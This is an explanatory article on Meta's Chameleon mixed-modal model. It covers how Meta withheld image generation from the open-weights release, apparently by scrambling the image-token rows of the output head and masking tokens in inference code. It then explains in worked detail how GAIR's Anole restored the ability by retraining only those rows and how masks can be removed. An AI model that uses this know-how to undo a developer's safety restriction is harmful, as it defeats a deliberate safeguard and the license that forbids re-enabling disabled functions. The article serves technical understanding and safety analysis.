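# Meta's Chameleon: image generation withheld from an open-weights release and restored by others

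## How Chameleon reads and writes images as tokens

Chameleon is a family of AI models that researchers at Meta's Fundamental AI Research group (FAIR) trained to take in and produce both text and images. The paper *Chameleon: Mixed-Modal Early-Fusion Foundation Models* described it in May 2024. Meta released two sizes of the model with open weights on June 18, 2024, so anyone who accepts the terms can download and change the trained parameters (the "weights"), but it withheld image output. Within three weeks, an academic group, the Generative AI Research Lab (GAIR), had restored image output by retraining a small part of the model. This small change was enough in large part because Chameleon handles images differently from most systems that combine them with text.

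### Tokens, logits and the softmax

A language model works on tokens. A program called a tokenizer first splits text into words and fragments of words and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model itself is a transformer, a stack of layers that represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers) and repeatedly updates that vector with information from earlier tokens. Chameleon's transformer largely follows that of Llama 2, Meta's text-only model of 2023, according to *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (Lee, Golden and colleagues, 2024), a study by Meta researchers of the computing resources such models need to run.

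All of this machinery serves one task: given the tokens so far, predict the next one. When the last layer has done its work, the current position has a final vector $h$. The output head, a matrix with one row $w_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, turns $h$ into a score for each possible next token, $z_i = w_i \cdot h$. This score is the token's logit. The softmax formula then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

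$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The person running the model chooses the temperature $T$; a low value concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$ their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. If someone overwrites the first logit with a huge negative number, that token's probability drops to practically zero and the other two rise to 73 and 27 percent. The layers below and $h$ stay the same.

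During training, the program takes the probability $p$ that the model gave to the actual next token at each position, computes the loss $-\log p$, and slightly adjusts the parameters of every layer and the output head to lower it. Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model with a small dataset, and the person doing it can choose to update only some of the parameters. To produce text, the software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

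### The path of an image

In this procedure, a token doesn't have to stand for a piece of a word. Chameleon extends the procedure to images with a separate network, the image tokenizer, which has an encoder, a decoder and a shared codebook. In *Chameleon*, a set of Georgia Tech lecture slides, Zhu, Loza and Zhu trace the technique to VQ-VAE, a 2017 method, and its 2021 refinement, VQGAN, on which Meta largely based its version. Meta added training terms that make the tokenizer reproduce faces and other prominent objects more accurately.

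Chameleon's encoder turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries, according to *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up project at Meta. Each token therefore covers a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. *ANOLE* (Chern, Su and colleagues, 2024), the paper in which GAIR reported restoring image output, explains that the encoder computes a vector for each patch, and a nearest-neighbor search replaces that vector with the closest entry in the codebook. The token records only that entry's number. Since 8,192 is 2 to the power of 13, each token carries 13 bits, and the whole picture shrinks from about 786,000 bytes of raw color values to under 1,700. This loses a good deal of detail, so the decoder can only rebuild an approximation.

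Chameleon's text and image tokens share a vocabulary of 65,536 entries. Image codes make up 8,192 of these, so one eighth of the rows in the output head belong to image tokens. A document with a photograph in the middle becomes a single sequence of text tokens, 1,024 image tokens, an end-of-image marker, and more text tokens. In Lee and colleagues' image captioning tests, the input was 1,030 tokens long, nearly all of them from the image.

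Chameleon generates images by reversing this process. Given a prompt such as a short caption, the transformer predicts 1,024 image tokens one at a time, each based on the prompt and the tokens before it. The decoder then looks up the corresponding codebook entries and turns them into pixels. The transformer has already determined what the picture shows, and the decoder adds texture and color without access to the prompt.

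One refinement makes the images follow the prompt more closely. At every step the software runs the model twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and compares the two sets of logits. Chameleon uses a variant known as contrastive decoding. The simplest member of the family, classifier-free guidance, is the easiest to write down, and Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Autoregressive Multi-Modal Models*, give it for Chameleon's predecessor:

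$$z = z_{\text{without}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{with}} - z_{\text{without}})$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary logits for the prompt, and a larger $\alpha$ amplifies the prompt's effect. Using the formula doubles the computation for a sequence that is already long. Lee and colleagues measured an average of about 160 seconds for one image on an Nvidia A100 processor, compared with 2.9 seconds for a 30-token caption, though they used only five samples for each task.

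Text and image tokens come out of one softmax, so the software around the model must check at each step whether the latest token is text or image, since the two need different decoders. It must also collect image tokens in blocks of 1,024. Zhu and colleagues point out that when a user wants only text or only images, the software must ignore any token of the other kind.

### One set of layers for understanding and generating

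In this design, which researchers call early fusion, images and text both become tokens before the first layer. If a web page in the training data has a paragraph about a lighthouse, then a photograph of it and a caption, the model must first predict the photograph's tokens from the paragraph, which is text-to-image generation. It must then predict the caption from the photograph, which is image understanding. Both tasks use the same form of loss and update the same layers.

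Chameleon's shared layers learned to generate images because Meta's researchers included image tokens in the training loss. Had they fed in the image tokens but left them out of the loss, the model would have learned to read images without learning to predict them. Because of this training, the final vector $h$ at a position inside an image carries information about which code should come next, and the image rows of the output head only have to turn that information into scores. Chern and colleagues based their project on the inference that a model pretrained on both text and images should, in theory, already be able to generate images.

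Most open models that could produce images in mid-2024 were built differently from Chameleon. Chern and colleagues list DreamLLM, Emu2 and MM-Interleaved among those that combine an image encoder, a language model already trained on text, and a diffusion model. A diffusion model itself generates images. It learns to reverse a process that adds noise to pictures, so it can start from noise and work toward an image, guided by text or another model's output. A developer can withhold image output from such a system by leaving the diffusion model out of the download, and anyone who wants to restore it must find or train another generator and connect it. In Chameleon, the only separate component on the output side is the tokenizer's decoder, which converts codes to pixels but does not compose the image.

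Meta chose not to attach a separate image generator because that approach has drawbacks. Lin and colleagues argue that separate encoders or decoders limit how well a model can combine information from text and images and alternate between them in one answer. Even Google's Gemini, which Chameleon's researchers considered the most similar model, used separate image decoders for generation, according to VentureBeat's *Meta introduces Chameleon, a state-of-the-art multimodal model*.

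Chameleon's image and text tokens pass through the same layers but seem to share less than that suggests. Lin and colleagues credit early fusion with a shared representation space for images and text, but *The Narrow Gate* (2024), a study of how information moves inside such models, found that Chameleon's vectors for image and text tokens stay in well-separated clusters from the first layer to the last. Information from an image reaches the text mainly through the single end-of-image token, and cutting attention to that token hurt performance more than cutting attention to all the image tokens. Lin and colleagues' own experiments fit these findings better than their description does. When they gave text and image tokens separate blocks inside each layer, a 1.4-billion-parameter model reached the same training loss as an ordinary one with 3.7 times less computation.

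Images and text share Chameleon's parameters, but their internal representations stay largely separate. This separation might make it easier to remove image generation from the layers without damaging the rest of the model. However, the evidence in *The Narrow Gate* concerns how information passes from image to text when the model interprets an image, so it remains unclear how much the mechanisms for generating images overlap with those for reading them.

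### From CM3Leon to Chameleon

In July 2023, Meta researchers published CM3Leon (pronounced "Chameleon"), an earlier model that also ran image and text tokens through one transformer. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) treats Chameleon as an extension of CM3Leon. The CM3Leon figures below come from Yu and colleagues, and the Chameleon figures come from Lin and colleagues and The Decoder's *Meta's Chameleon AI model blends text and images*.

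| | CM3Leon (2023) | Chameleon (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Image size in pixels | 256 × 256 | 512 × 512 |
| Tokens per image | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Image codes | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Largest model | 7 billion parameters | 34 billion parameters |
| Training tokens, largest model | 2.4 trillion | about 10 trillion |

Chameleon encodes an image with four times as many pixels in the same number of tokens, so each token represents a patch four times as large.

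Yu and colleagues reported that CM3Leon achieved a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 4.88 on captions from MS-COCO, a common collection of captioned photographs. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, scored 12.60 in the same comparison. The 4.88 somewhat overstates CM3Leon's ability, because the model was given two retrieved example documents for each prompt, and it scored 10.82 without them. The researchers also generated eight images for every prompt and had another model choose the best. Still, the result was good evidence that a transformer predicting image tokens could compete with diffusion models.

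Meta's researchers trained Chameleon in two sizes, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters. (Meta's download page on Hugging Face lists the larger one as 30 billion.) The training data held 4.4 trillion tokens of plain text, image-text pairs and documents in which text and images alternate, and the two sizes together took more than 5 million hours on Nvidia A100 processors, VentureBeat reported. The Decoder says the larger model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which would be consistent with going over the data a little more than twice. Armen Aghajanyan, one of the researchers, said in May 2024 that the model had finished training five months earlier.

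According to Zhu and colleagues, the team used very large, uncurated datasets for the first 80 percent of the training steps, then reduced their weight and mixed in smaller datasets of higher quality. The team then fine-tuned the model on curated examples in categories that included image generation, text, code, visual chat, mixed text-and-image answers and safety. Meta therefore deliberately trained the model to generate images at both stages.

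Using one softmax for both text and images caused problems during training. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the formula does not prevent the logits from drifting upward. The researchers found that text and images competed, each increasing the size of its own internal values. In larger models and long runs, these values approached the limit of the number format. To address this, the team added extra normalization inside the layers and a small penalty on the denominator of the final softmax, among other changes.

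The team's claims about Chameleon's images were modest next to the FID figure for CM3Leon. A May 17, 2024 post that appears in Tom's Guide's *Meta just dropped an open source GPT-4o style model* credits the model with "non-trivial image generation, all in a single model." The benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues list from the paper cover text-only and image-to-text tasks, and none evaluates generated images.

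The paper's evidence on generation came from human judges, who rated whole answers that alternated text and images. Annotators wrote prompts, and the team kept 1,048 that called for such answers. The researchers compared Chameleon with OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro, which could only return text, so they had those models write captions where images belonged and passed the captions to DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. Three annotators judged each response. They preferred the 34-billion-parameter Chameleon overall, as The Decoder reported, though Zhu and colleagues thought the margin too small to be significant and noted that the Gemini pipeline did better when partly successful answers also counted. Because the judges rated text and images together, their preference is weak evidence of Chameleon's image quality. Others measured it independently only after outsiders had restored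 the model's image generation.

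## June 2024: what Meta released and how image output was disabled

On June 18, 2024, Meta released a version of Chameleon that accepts text and images but outputs only text. The version that judges rated in Meta's human evaluation could also generate images. On its research blog, Meta (2024) described the Chameleon release as "key components" of the 7B and 34B models. FAIR published five other research projects the same day, including a text-to-music model and AudioSeal, a tool that detects AI-generated speech.

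### The download and who could get it

Meta listed the components of the release in its code repository's README. Besides the two sets of weights, developers got code for running the models, a browser-based viewer for inputs and outputs, and the prompts from Meta's human evaluation. Some of these prompts are mixed-modal, so they apparently test an ability that the released models lacked.

The list includes no training code. Chern and colleagues, who later restored image output, thank the contributors to a code change in Hugging Face's open-source Transformers library and call the change crucial to their own training code.

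Developers could ask Meta for access and receive a download link by email. Meta also offers the models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On the page for the smaller one, *facebook/chameleon-7b*, visitors must log in, accept the license and use policy, and share their contact information before downloading it. Meta could therefore see who downloaded the files directly from it, but the Hugging Face user eastwind also uploaded copies of both models, the larger one as *meta-chameleon-30b*. The license allows redistribution under the same terms.

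Meta's *Chameleon Research License* (2024) permits only "Noncommercial Research Uses" of the models. Meta defines these broadly to include research, development, education, processing and analysis, provided that commercial advantage or payment isn't the main purpose. The definition doesn't require a university post, so a student or hobbyist seems to qualify as readily as an academic laboratory. Meta excludes people in countries under comprehensive sanctions.

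### Meta's stated reasons

Meta addressed the missing image output briefly in its blog post. It said it had safety tuned the models and taken steps to develop them responsibly, but recognized that "risks remain." The next sentence reads, "At this time, we are not releasing the Chameleon image generation model." The order suggests that the risks were the reason, although Meta didn't say so explicitly. It also didn't name a specific harm, such as fake photographs of real people or sexual images, or estimate how much damage a freely available Chameleon with image output could do. The words "at this time" left open the possibility of a later release.

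Meta also said it hoped the released models would encourage researchers to design new ways to detect and mitigate the risks of generative models. A Chameleon that outputs only text is of limited use for research on detecting generated images, because it produces no images to test a detector on. Researchers could still study how the image tokenizer changes an ordinary photograph if they had both its encoder and decoder.

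Meta's shorter newsroom post about the release, *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale*, didn't mention that the public version lacked image generation. The heading of its Chameleon section said the model can process and generate both text and images, and the section said it can output any combination of the two. The Decoder described the release in the same way, but Tom's Guide reported that the public version could generate only text.

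The newsroom post shares several sentences with the blog post almost word for word, so someone most likely shortened the longer text and dropped the qualification. Both posts also describe the Chameleon family as a whole, which could generate images inside Meta.

The phrase "the Chameleon image generation model" is hard to interpret. Hugging Face's documentation similarly says that the "image generation module is not released yet," but Chameleon has no such module. Meta may have meant a separate copy of the weights with working image output, or used "model" loosely for the ability to generate images.

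### Safety tuning

"Safety tuned" most likely refers to the fine-tuning that followed the main training run. The Georgia Tech lecture slides on Chameleon describe this as a lightweight stage of supervised fine-tuning, in which researchers train a model on prompts paired with the answers they want. In this stage, Meta reused Llama 2 and Code Llama examples for text and code, and also trained Chameleon to generate images on request and to respond safely.

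Tom's Guide reported that Meta had "purposefully increased" the safety levels of the public version. This could mean that the released weights went through extra tuning, but Meta's own statements don't confirm it, and the article may only be paraphrasing "safety tuned." Hugging Face advises users to ask a more concrete question if the model refuses to answer, which suggests that the tuning led it to refuse some harmless open questions.

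Meta relied on trained refusals to limit Chameleon's text output but blocked its image output completely. Safety tuning is meant to make the model refuse only certain kinds of request, such as a question about making a weapon. The block on images covered every request, including harmless ones. Meta didn't explain why it thought refusals were enough for text but not for images.

### The license and the use policy

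Section 2 of Meta's license allows users to copy, distribute and modify the models and to create derivative works, free of charge. Under section 7, users own the modifications they make. Fine-tuning modifies a model, so taken alone, these sections would allow a researcher to retrain any part of Chameleon.

Section 3 limits this freedom: users may not circumvent security or safety measures, use any means "to enable functionality disabled by Meta," or help anyone else do so. Meta's Acceptable Use Policy, which is part of the license, repeats that phrase and extends the ban to anyone who "facilitates" such an action. Publishing a model with restored image output, or instructions for restoring it, would probably count as facilitating.

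The two provisions are consistent because the rights in section 2 depend on compliance with the rest of the agreement. A user may modify the model, except in ways that turn a disabled function back on. The exception depends on the result, not the technique. Fine-tuning the image rows of the output head on photographs is the same kind of operation as fine-tuning the text rows on legal documents, but only the first could restore a function Meta had disabled.

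"Disabled" is probably the right word for what Meta did to image output, though this is open to some argument. Meta had trained the layers to generate images, and the download included those layers. GAIR, an outside group, later had to discover for itself that the image rows of the output head held abnormal values, which also supports calling image output disabled. The argument against the word is that Meta's blog post described an image generation model that Meta was "not releasing," and users cannot re-enable something that was never in the download. On that reading, someone who trains new image rows adds an ability the release never had.

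The license has no exception for safety research, even though Meta had invited researchers to work on mitigation. A team that wanted to measure how easily image output could be restored would have needed Meta's permission or risked a breach. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then stop using and delete the Chameleon materials. Users would still own their changes, because the ownership section survives termination, but a retrained output row does nothing without Meta's layers.

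The use policy also lists forbidden uses, including the exploitation of children, impersonation, disinformation and pornography. This list comes closer to naming harms than the blog post does. An image generator could be used for all of these, but the list also applies to text, and Meta didn't cite it as a reason for withholding image output.

The license text may not be final. The copy hosted by Wind River, a software company, still has placeholders where Meta should have inserted links, including in the definition of "Chameleon," but the restrictions are clear enough without the links.

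### Abnormal values in the output head

Meta documented that the released models produced only text but did not explain how it had disabled image output. Most of what outsiders know about the method comes from GAIR, whose researchers described their investigation in *Fine-Tuning Token-Based Large Multimodal Models*, a post on the blog of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

The researchers first tested whether the released model could still interpret pictures. It described them well in text, so they inferred that the image encoder and transformer layers were working and that image output had most likely been disabled in the output head, which comes after the layers. They then plotted the output head's values as a heat map. The rows for tokens 4 to 8197, which they identify as the image tokens, looked clearly abnormal, "as if noise has been added."

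That range contains 8,194 rows, two more than the number of image codes. The extra two could be the markers that open and close an image, though the GAIR researchers don't explain the difference. In the 7B model, each row has 4,096 numbers, according to the settings in Hugging Face's documentation, so the abnormal rows contain about 33.6 million numbers, or half a percent of the model. Meta would have needed only a short script to replace them, with no retraining.

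A heat map can show that something is wrong with the values but not how they got that way. Meta might have replaced the rows with random numbers, which would have left no trace of the original values, or added noise to the trained ones, which might have left some. GAIR published no statistics that would distinguish the two. The rows had probably been trained, because Meta included image tokens in the training loss and its researchers demonstrated generated images in May. Working rows must therefore have existed, and the simplest explanation is that Meta altered them before publication.

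### A worked example with five tokens

A small example shows why noisy rows and token masking have different effects. Suppose the vocabulary has three text tokens and two image tokens, A and B, and the model is partway through a picture whose correct next token is A. The final vector is $h = (1, 2)$.

Let the text rows of the output head be $(1, 0)$, $(0, 0.5)$ and $(2, -1)$, which give logits of 1, 1 and 0. Let the trained image rows be $(0, 2)$ for A and $(1, 0.5)$ for B, with logits of 4 and 2. Now replace the two image rows with the random values $(0.3, -0.4)$ and $(-0.2, 0.6)$. The logit of A falls to −0.5 and that of B to 1, although $h$ is the same as before. The softmax at a temperature of 1 gives these probabilities, in percent:

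| Next token | Trained rows | Trained rows, image tokens masked | Noisy rows | Noisy rows, text tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 4 | 42 | 28 | 0 |
| Text 2 | 4 | 42 | 28 | 0 |
| Text 3 | 1 | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| Image A (correct) | 80 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Image B | 11 | 0 | 28 | 82 |

With trained rows, the model picks the correct image token 80 percent of the time. A mask on the image tokens prevents this and shifts their probability to the text tokens. The mask leaves the trained rows in place, so anyone who deletes it restores the 80 percent accuracy.

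The noisy rows have a more lasting effect. A's probability drops to 6 percent, and no change to the surrounding software can repair it. In the last column, a user masks the text tokens to force the model to continue the picture. The model then has to choose between A and B, and it usually chooses B. The real model would choose this way 1,024 times in a row, from 8,192 codes each time, and the decoder would turn the resulting codes into a meaningless pattern.

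The information about the correct token is still in $h$, whose second component is large. The trained row for A, $(0, 2)$, doubled that component to give A its score. Finding a suitable row again will recover the 80 percent without changing anything below the output head. GAIR did this by training new rows on example images.

### Token masking in the software

Inference code, the software that runs a finished model, can also block Chameleon's image output, whatever the weights contain. One relevant file carries Meta's copyright notice, but the available copy is one that GAIR adapted for Anole, its restored model. This copy handles text and images in separate modes.

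In text mode, the program allows text tokens, the token that ends an answer and, if the image option is on, the marker that opens an image. It masks all other tokens. Once the model picks the opening marker, the program switches to image mode and allows only image tokens. After 1,024 of them, the program inserts the closing marker and returns to text mode. It also blocks the opening marker near the maximum length of 4,096 tokens, where a whole image would no longer fit.

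Image mode has its own sampling settings, which separately control how closely the new picture follows the text in the prompt and how closely it follows the images. At each step, the program runs the model on three versions of the prompt: the full prompt, the prompt with only its images, and an empty one.

The image option is on by default in GAIR's copy. Turning it off removes the opening marker from the list of allowed tokens, so the model answers only in text. GAIR modified the file, so Meta may have chosen a different default. Chern and colleagues say they based most of their inference code on Meta's, so the two-mode design probably came from Meta. If it did, Meta published most of the software needed to generate images along with a model that could no longer use it.

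Other developers added Chameleon support to their own programs, including llama.cpp, which is widely used to run models on ordinary computers. The list of changes in llama.cpp's *llama : add support for Chameleon (#8543)* includes "suppress image token output," so the masking there is explicit. Hugging Face's Transformers version also returned only text. vLLM, a program for running models on servers, converts input pictures into image tokens and keeps a list of those tokens' numbers, which a mask would need. Transformers and vLLM probably both mask image tokens in much the same way as llama.cpp.

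Even when noise has made the image rows useless for generating images, they can interfere with text unless they are masked. Suppose the model is writing a sentence and the right word has a logit of 10. If the image rows are intact, training keeps their logits very low at such a point, say −10 each, and all 8,192 of them together get about 0.002 percent of the probability. If noise undid this training and raised their logits to around 0, each image token would still be very unlikely, but together they would get 27 percent, and image tokens would keep appearing in the middle of sentences. The real figure depends on the size of the noise, which GAIR didn't report. Still, a developer who wanted clean text from the released weights had good reason to mask the image tokens, even without intending to enforce Meta's restriction.

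Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can remove a mask, often by changing a single line of code. The altered rows are harder to get around because the change is in the weights, so every copy includes it.

### Whether Meta released the image decoder

The decoder is the other component that Chameleon needs only for image output, and outsiders disagreed about whether Meta had released it. In *Where is the weight of vqmodel's decoder?*, the Hugging Face user kowaides asked how to test the quality of the tokenizer's reconstructions. Someone who apparently worked on the Transformers library replied that Meta's team had not released the decoder and that a different lab had trained one. GAIR's account doesn't fit this. Its researchers describe retraining only rows of the output head, yet their model produced pictures through a VQGAN decoder.

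The size of Meta's tokenizer files suggests that they include the image decoder. In eastwind's copies of the two models, each tokenizer folder has a 281-megabyte file called vqgan.ckpt. Hugging Face's documentation gives the tokenizer's main settings, including the number of channels at each of five resolutions. In a standard VQGAN with these settings, the encoder and codebook have about 29 million parameters, which would take up about 117 megabytes at four bytes each. A matching decoder would add around 39 million parameters and bring the total to about 275 megabytes, close to the size of the actual file.

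This estimate is based on a standard design, and both copies come from one user, so it isn't proof by itself. The inference code supports it, though, because it loads a single VQGAN file and uses it both to encode the user's pictures and to turn image tokens back into pixels. If the file had contained only an encoder, the second function would have failed, and GAIR would have needed to train a decoder before it could show any pictures.

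The Hugging Face reply was probably wrong about Meta's download, since there is strong evidence that Meta released the decoder. It was right about the Transformers library, whose version of Chameleon left out the decoder at the time. Someone who knew only that version would have found no decoder weights. The "different lab" may well have been GAIR, whose work the reply seems to have misdescribed.

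Withholding the decoder would have made image output harder to restore, but not impossible. The download had to include the encoder and the codebook, because the model needs them to take images as input. Anyone with both can train a new decoder by encoding ordinary photographs and teaching a network to rebuild them from the codes. This requires no captions or access to Chameleon's layers.

### Why the other layers had to stay intact

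Meta wanted the released model to answer questions about pictures, which limited what it could remove. When a user submits a photograph, the model looks up a vector for each of the photograph's image tokens in an embedding table, a matrix with one row per token. The model's layers then process these vectors, and later text positions use the results to produce an answer. Damaging the encoder, the embedding table or the layers would have harmed image understanding as well as image generation.

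The model doesn't need the image rows of the output head to read a picture, because the user has already supplied all the image tokens and the software has no use for predictions of the next one. The software uses the output head only when the answer begins, and then only the text rows. Some language models use a single matrix as both embedding table and output head, and noise in the image rows of such a matrix would have left the model unable to read pictures. Chameleon keeps the two separate, according to the default settings in Hugging Face's documentation, so Meta could scramble the image rows of the output head without affecting those of the embedding table.

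Meta could instead have trained the layers themselves to forget how to generate images. This would have taken much more work, because every layer also processes text, and Meta would have had to check that captioning, question answering and ordinary conversation still worked afterwards. Chameleon keeps image and text vectors largely apart, but the training would also have had to remove the ability to generate images while keeping the ability to read them, and both involve image vectors.

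Reading and generating images overlap especially closely in a model that predicts one token at a time, because the layers perform the same calculation on an image token whether it came from a user's photograph or from the model's previous step. The released Chameleon therefore still computes a final vector at every patch of a photograph it reads, and with the original output rows in place, that vector would yield a prediction of the next patch.

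## July 2024: Anole restores image output

The altered rows kept image output from outsiders for about twenty days. In July 2024, Ethan Chern, Jiadi Su, Yan Ma and Pengfei Liu of GAIR published Anole, a version of Chameleon-7B that generates images again. Their project page also lists affiliations with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. They released the weights, the code for training and running the model, and the fine-tuning data, so anyone could download a Chameleon with working image output without training anything.

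### Why GAIR wanted image output

Open text models such as Alpaca, Vicuna and Mistral quickly followed Meta's release of LLaMA in February 2023, but according to the paper, open models that also handle images developed more slowly. Chern and colleagues objected that many of these could interpret images but not produce them, that most added vision to a language model trained only on text, and that those that did generate images relied on a separate diffusion model. GAIR wanted to develop image-text models the way researchers already developed text models, with one transformer predicting one token after another.

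The Anole paper compares six existing models on whether they work without a diffusion model, learned from images as well as text during pretraining, represent everything as tokens, and can produce interleaved text and images in their public version. Only Chameleon met the first three criteria, and it failed the last because Meta had withheld image output.

Chern and colleagues don't discuss Meta's decision to withhold image generation or mention its remark that risks remained. They write that the public version "does not support" image generation, list this among its limitations, and present Anole as a way to give researchers the model's full potential. In a later post on ICLR Blogposts, the group said the missing ability had dampened many researchers' enthusiasm. The paper lists the safety of generated images as one of four questions for future research and mentions it again in a disclaimer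 at the end.

### Training only the image rows

GAIR had to teach the model to score image tokens again without damaging its handling of text or its understanding of pictures. It froze every parameter except the output-head rows for image tokens. The paper describes this as fine-tuning "only the logits" for those tokens, but logits are calculated values, so the training must have changed the rows that produce them.

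The later post names the loss as cross-entropy, the same $-\log p$ that language models use in pretraining. For $N$ image tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{w_{y_t}\cdot h_t}}{\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot h_t}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the final vector at position $t$, $y_t$ is the image token that comes next in the training picture, and $w_j$ is the output-head row for token $j$.

In the simplest form of training, the program looks at one position at a time and changes each image row like this:

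$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,(a_i - p_i)\,h$$

Here $a_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token, $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The row for the correct token moves toward $h$, which raises that token's score the next time a similar vector appears. The rows for the other image tokens move away from $h$, and the rows for tokens the model gave the highest probability move furthest.

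The same formula would apply to the text rows, but the program does not update them. It also freezes the layers below the output head, which ordinary training would also update. As a result, $h$ for a given training picture does not change during training. The new rows have to fit a fixed set of vectors, which is a much easier problem than training a transformer. With the vectors fixed, the loss is convex in the rows, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

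### One training step worked by hand

In the five-token example from the previous section, the final vector is $h = (1, 2)$ and the correct next token is image token A. Noise has left A with the row $(0.3, -0.4)$ and B with $(-0.2, 0.6)$, so A has a probability of 6 percent and B has 28 percent.

Take one step with $\eta = 1$. The row for A gains 0.94 times $h$ and becomes about $(1.24, 1.48)$. The row for B loses 0.28 times $h$ and becomes about $(-0.48, 0.04)$. A's logit rises from −0.5 to 4.2, while B's falls from 1 to −0.4. The three text rows keep their logits of 1, 1 and 0. In percent, the probabilities change as follows:

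| Next token | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 28 | 4 |
| Text 2 | 28 | 4 |
| Text 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Image A (correct) | 6 | 90 |
| Image B | 28 | 1 |

After one training step on one example, the model gives A a higher probability than the 80 percent it had with Meta's rows. However, the new row for A differs from the original, $(0, 2)$, and this affects other parts of the picture. Suppose another position has the final vector $(-2, 1)$ and its correct token is also A. The original rows would give A 79 percent there, but the new rows give it 8 percent and make B more likely. This vector is at right angles to the first one, so the training step did not change the scores that the noise had produced for it.

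Training the rows therefore requires examples whose final vectors point in many different directions. Each vector in Chameleon-7B has 4,096 components, and the rows must distinguish 8,192 image codes. A handful of patches wouldn't be enough, but a few thousand pictures supply millions of positions.

Training can also succeed without recovering Meta's original rows, as long as the new rows give similar scores on the kinds of vectors that occur inside pictures. GAIR had no copy of the originals, so it couldn't measure how close its rows came to them.

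### Data, parameters and computing time

GAIR took its training pictures from the art portion of LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned images from the web. Chern and colleagues say they followed the "less is more" principle, which holds that a model that learned a great deal in pretraining needs only a small fine-tuning set. They call their set carefully curated but don't explain how they chose the images.

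Their figures agree with what outsiders know about the model's dimensions:

| | Reported by Chern and colleagues | Calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Image tokens | about 6 million, from 5,859 images | 5,859 × 1,024 = 5,999,616 |
| Trained parameters | fewer than 40 million | 8,194 × 4,096 = 33,562,624 |
| Share of the model | "just a few parameters" | 33.6 million of 7.04 billion, or 0.48% |
| Computing time | about 30 minutes on 8 A100 processors | 4 processor-hours |

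The total of 7.04 billion parameters comes from Meta's download page. Anole's reported figure of fewer than 40 million retrained parameters helps confirm that only part of the output head was retrained, since the whole head has 65,536 rows and about 268 million parameters.

Anole's weights differ from Chameleon's only in the retrained rows, which take up about 67 megabytes at two bytes per number, compared with roughly 14 gigabytes for the full model.

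Meta used 5 million A100 hours to pretrain both sizes of Chameleon, over a million times the 4 that GAIR used. A fairer comparison would count only the 7B model, but the published total doesn't separate the two. If both sizes were trained on the same number of tokens and compute rose in proportion to the number of parameters, the 7B model would account for about a sixth of the total, or some 850,000 hours. That would still be about 200,000 times what GAIR used.

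The four processor-hours cover only the final training run. The paper doesn't report how many failed attempts came before it, or how long the researchers spent working out which part of the model to retrain. Given the publication date, they had less than three weeks, including the time to write the paper. The work probably depended mostly on the researchers' skill, and their published code greatly reduced how much skill the next team would need.

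Meta researchers measured about 160 seconds for Chameleon to generate one image on one A100, but training on an image is much faster. The later post says that training went through the images three times. If that describes the same run, the eight processors handled about 18 million tokens in half an hour, or a little over one image per second each. Generation is slow because the model must finish each token before it can start the next. During training the whole image is already known, so the model can process all 1,024 positions at once.

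The small dataset is also evidence that the ability came from Chameleon's pretraining. On average, each image code is the correct next token about 730 times in 6 million tokens, while its row has 4,096 numbers to adjust. Every other position also trains the row by pushing it away from vectors that belong to other codes. Still, 5,859 art images couldn't have taught a model what Times Square looks like or how a croissant differs from a coffee cup. The pretraining data was more than 700,000 times larger, and the frozen layers kept what the model had learned from it.

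Another project, Align-Anything, restored image output with somewhat less data. Its *Chameleon Plus Fine-Tuning Pipeline* describes training the original Chameleon-7B on about 4,600 images from the LAION art collection. GAIR's success therefore didn't depend on a particular set of images.

### The evidence for image quality

As evidence, Chern and colleagues show example images for more than a dozen prompts, including a lakeside at sunrise, a Tokyo street at night, a slice of pizza, an impressionist café and dinosaurs strolling through Times Square. A few prompts are harder tests of accuracy, such as one for the word "Anole" on a piece of paper and another for three stacked cubes, each with its own color and letter.

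The researchers conclude from these pictures that Anole's images are of high quality and "closely adhere to the given instructions." They don't say how many images they generated for each prompt or how they picked the ones they printed, so the pictures don't show how often the model succeeds. The paper also gives no FID or GenEval score, which would have allowed a comparison with CM3Leon or with diffusion models. The researchers leave the comparison with diffusion models to others.

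In its model card, GAIR credits Anole with an "exceptional ability to follow nuanced instructions" in preliminary tests, but the paper lists better instruction following first among its future work. The group's later experiments, which did include a benchmark, support the paper's more cautious account.

The paper also prints four answers that interleave text and images: a recipe for eggs, a guide to traditional Chinese dishes, an introduction to the Armenian city of Gyumri, and a reply to a question about the color of a polar bear's fur. It describes the fine-tuning data only as images and mentions no documents in which text and pictures alternate. If the data contained none, the model must have learned from Meta's training to insert relevant pictures in the middle of an answer.

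The examples are less informative about how well the text and images fit together. In the polar bear answer, the text follows the picture and describes "the image above" as showing a bear in its natural habitat. The model could have written this from the request alone, since the user had asked for a photograph of a bear in the wild. The Gyumri answer introduces a picture of a cathedral from the 3rd century, though the city's main cathedral dates from the 19th. Chern and colleagues praise this answer for its detail. Their training didn't cause the mistake, since the text rows are Meta's, but it suggests that nobody checked the examples closely.

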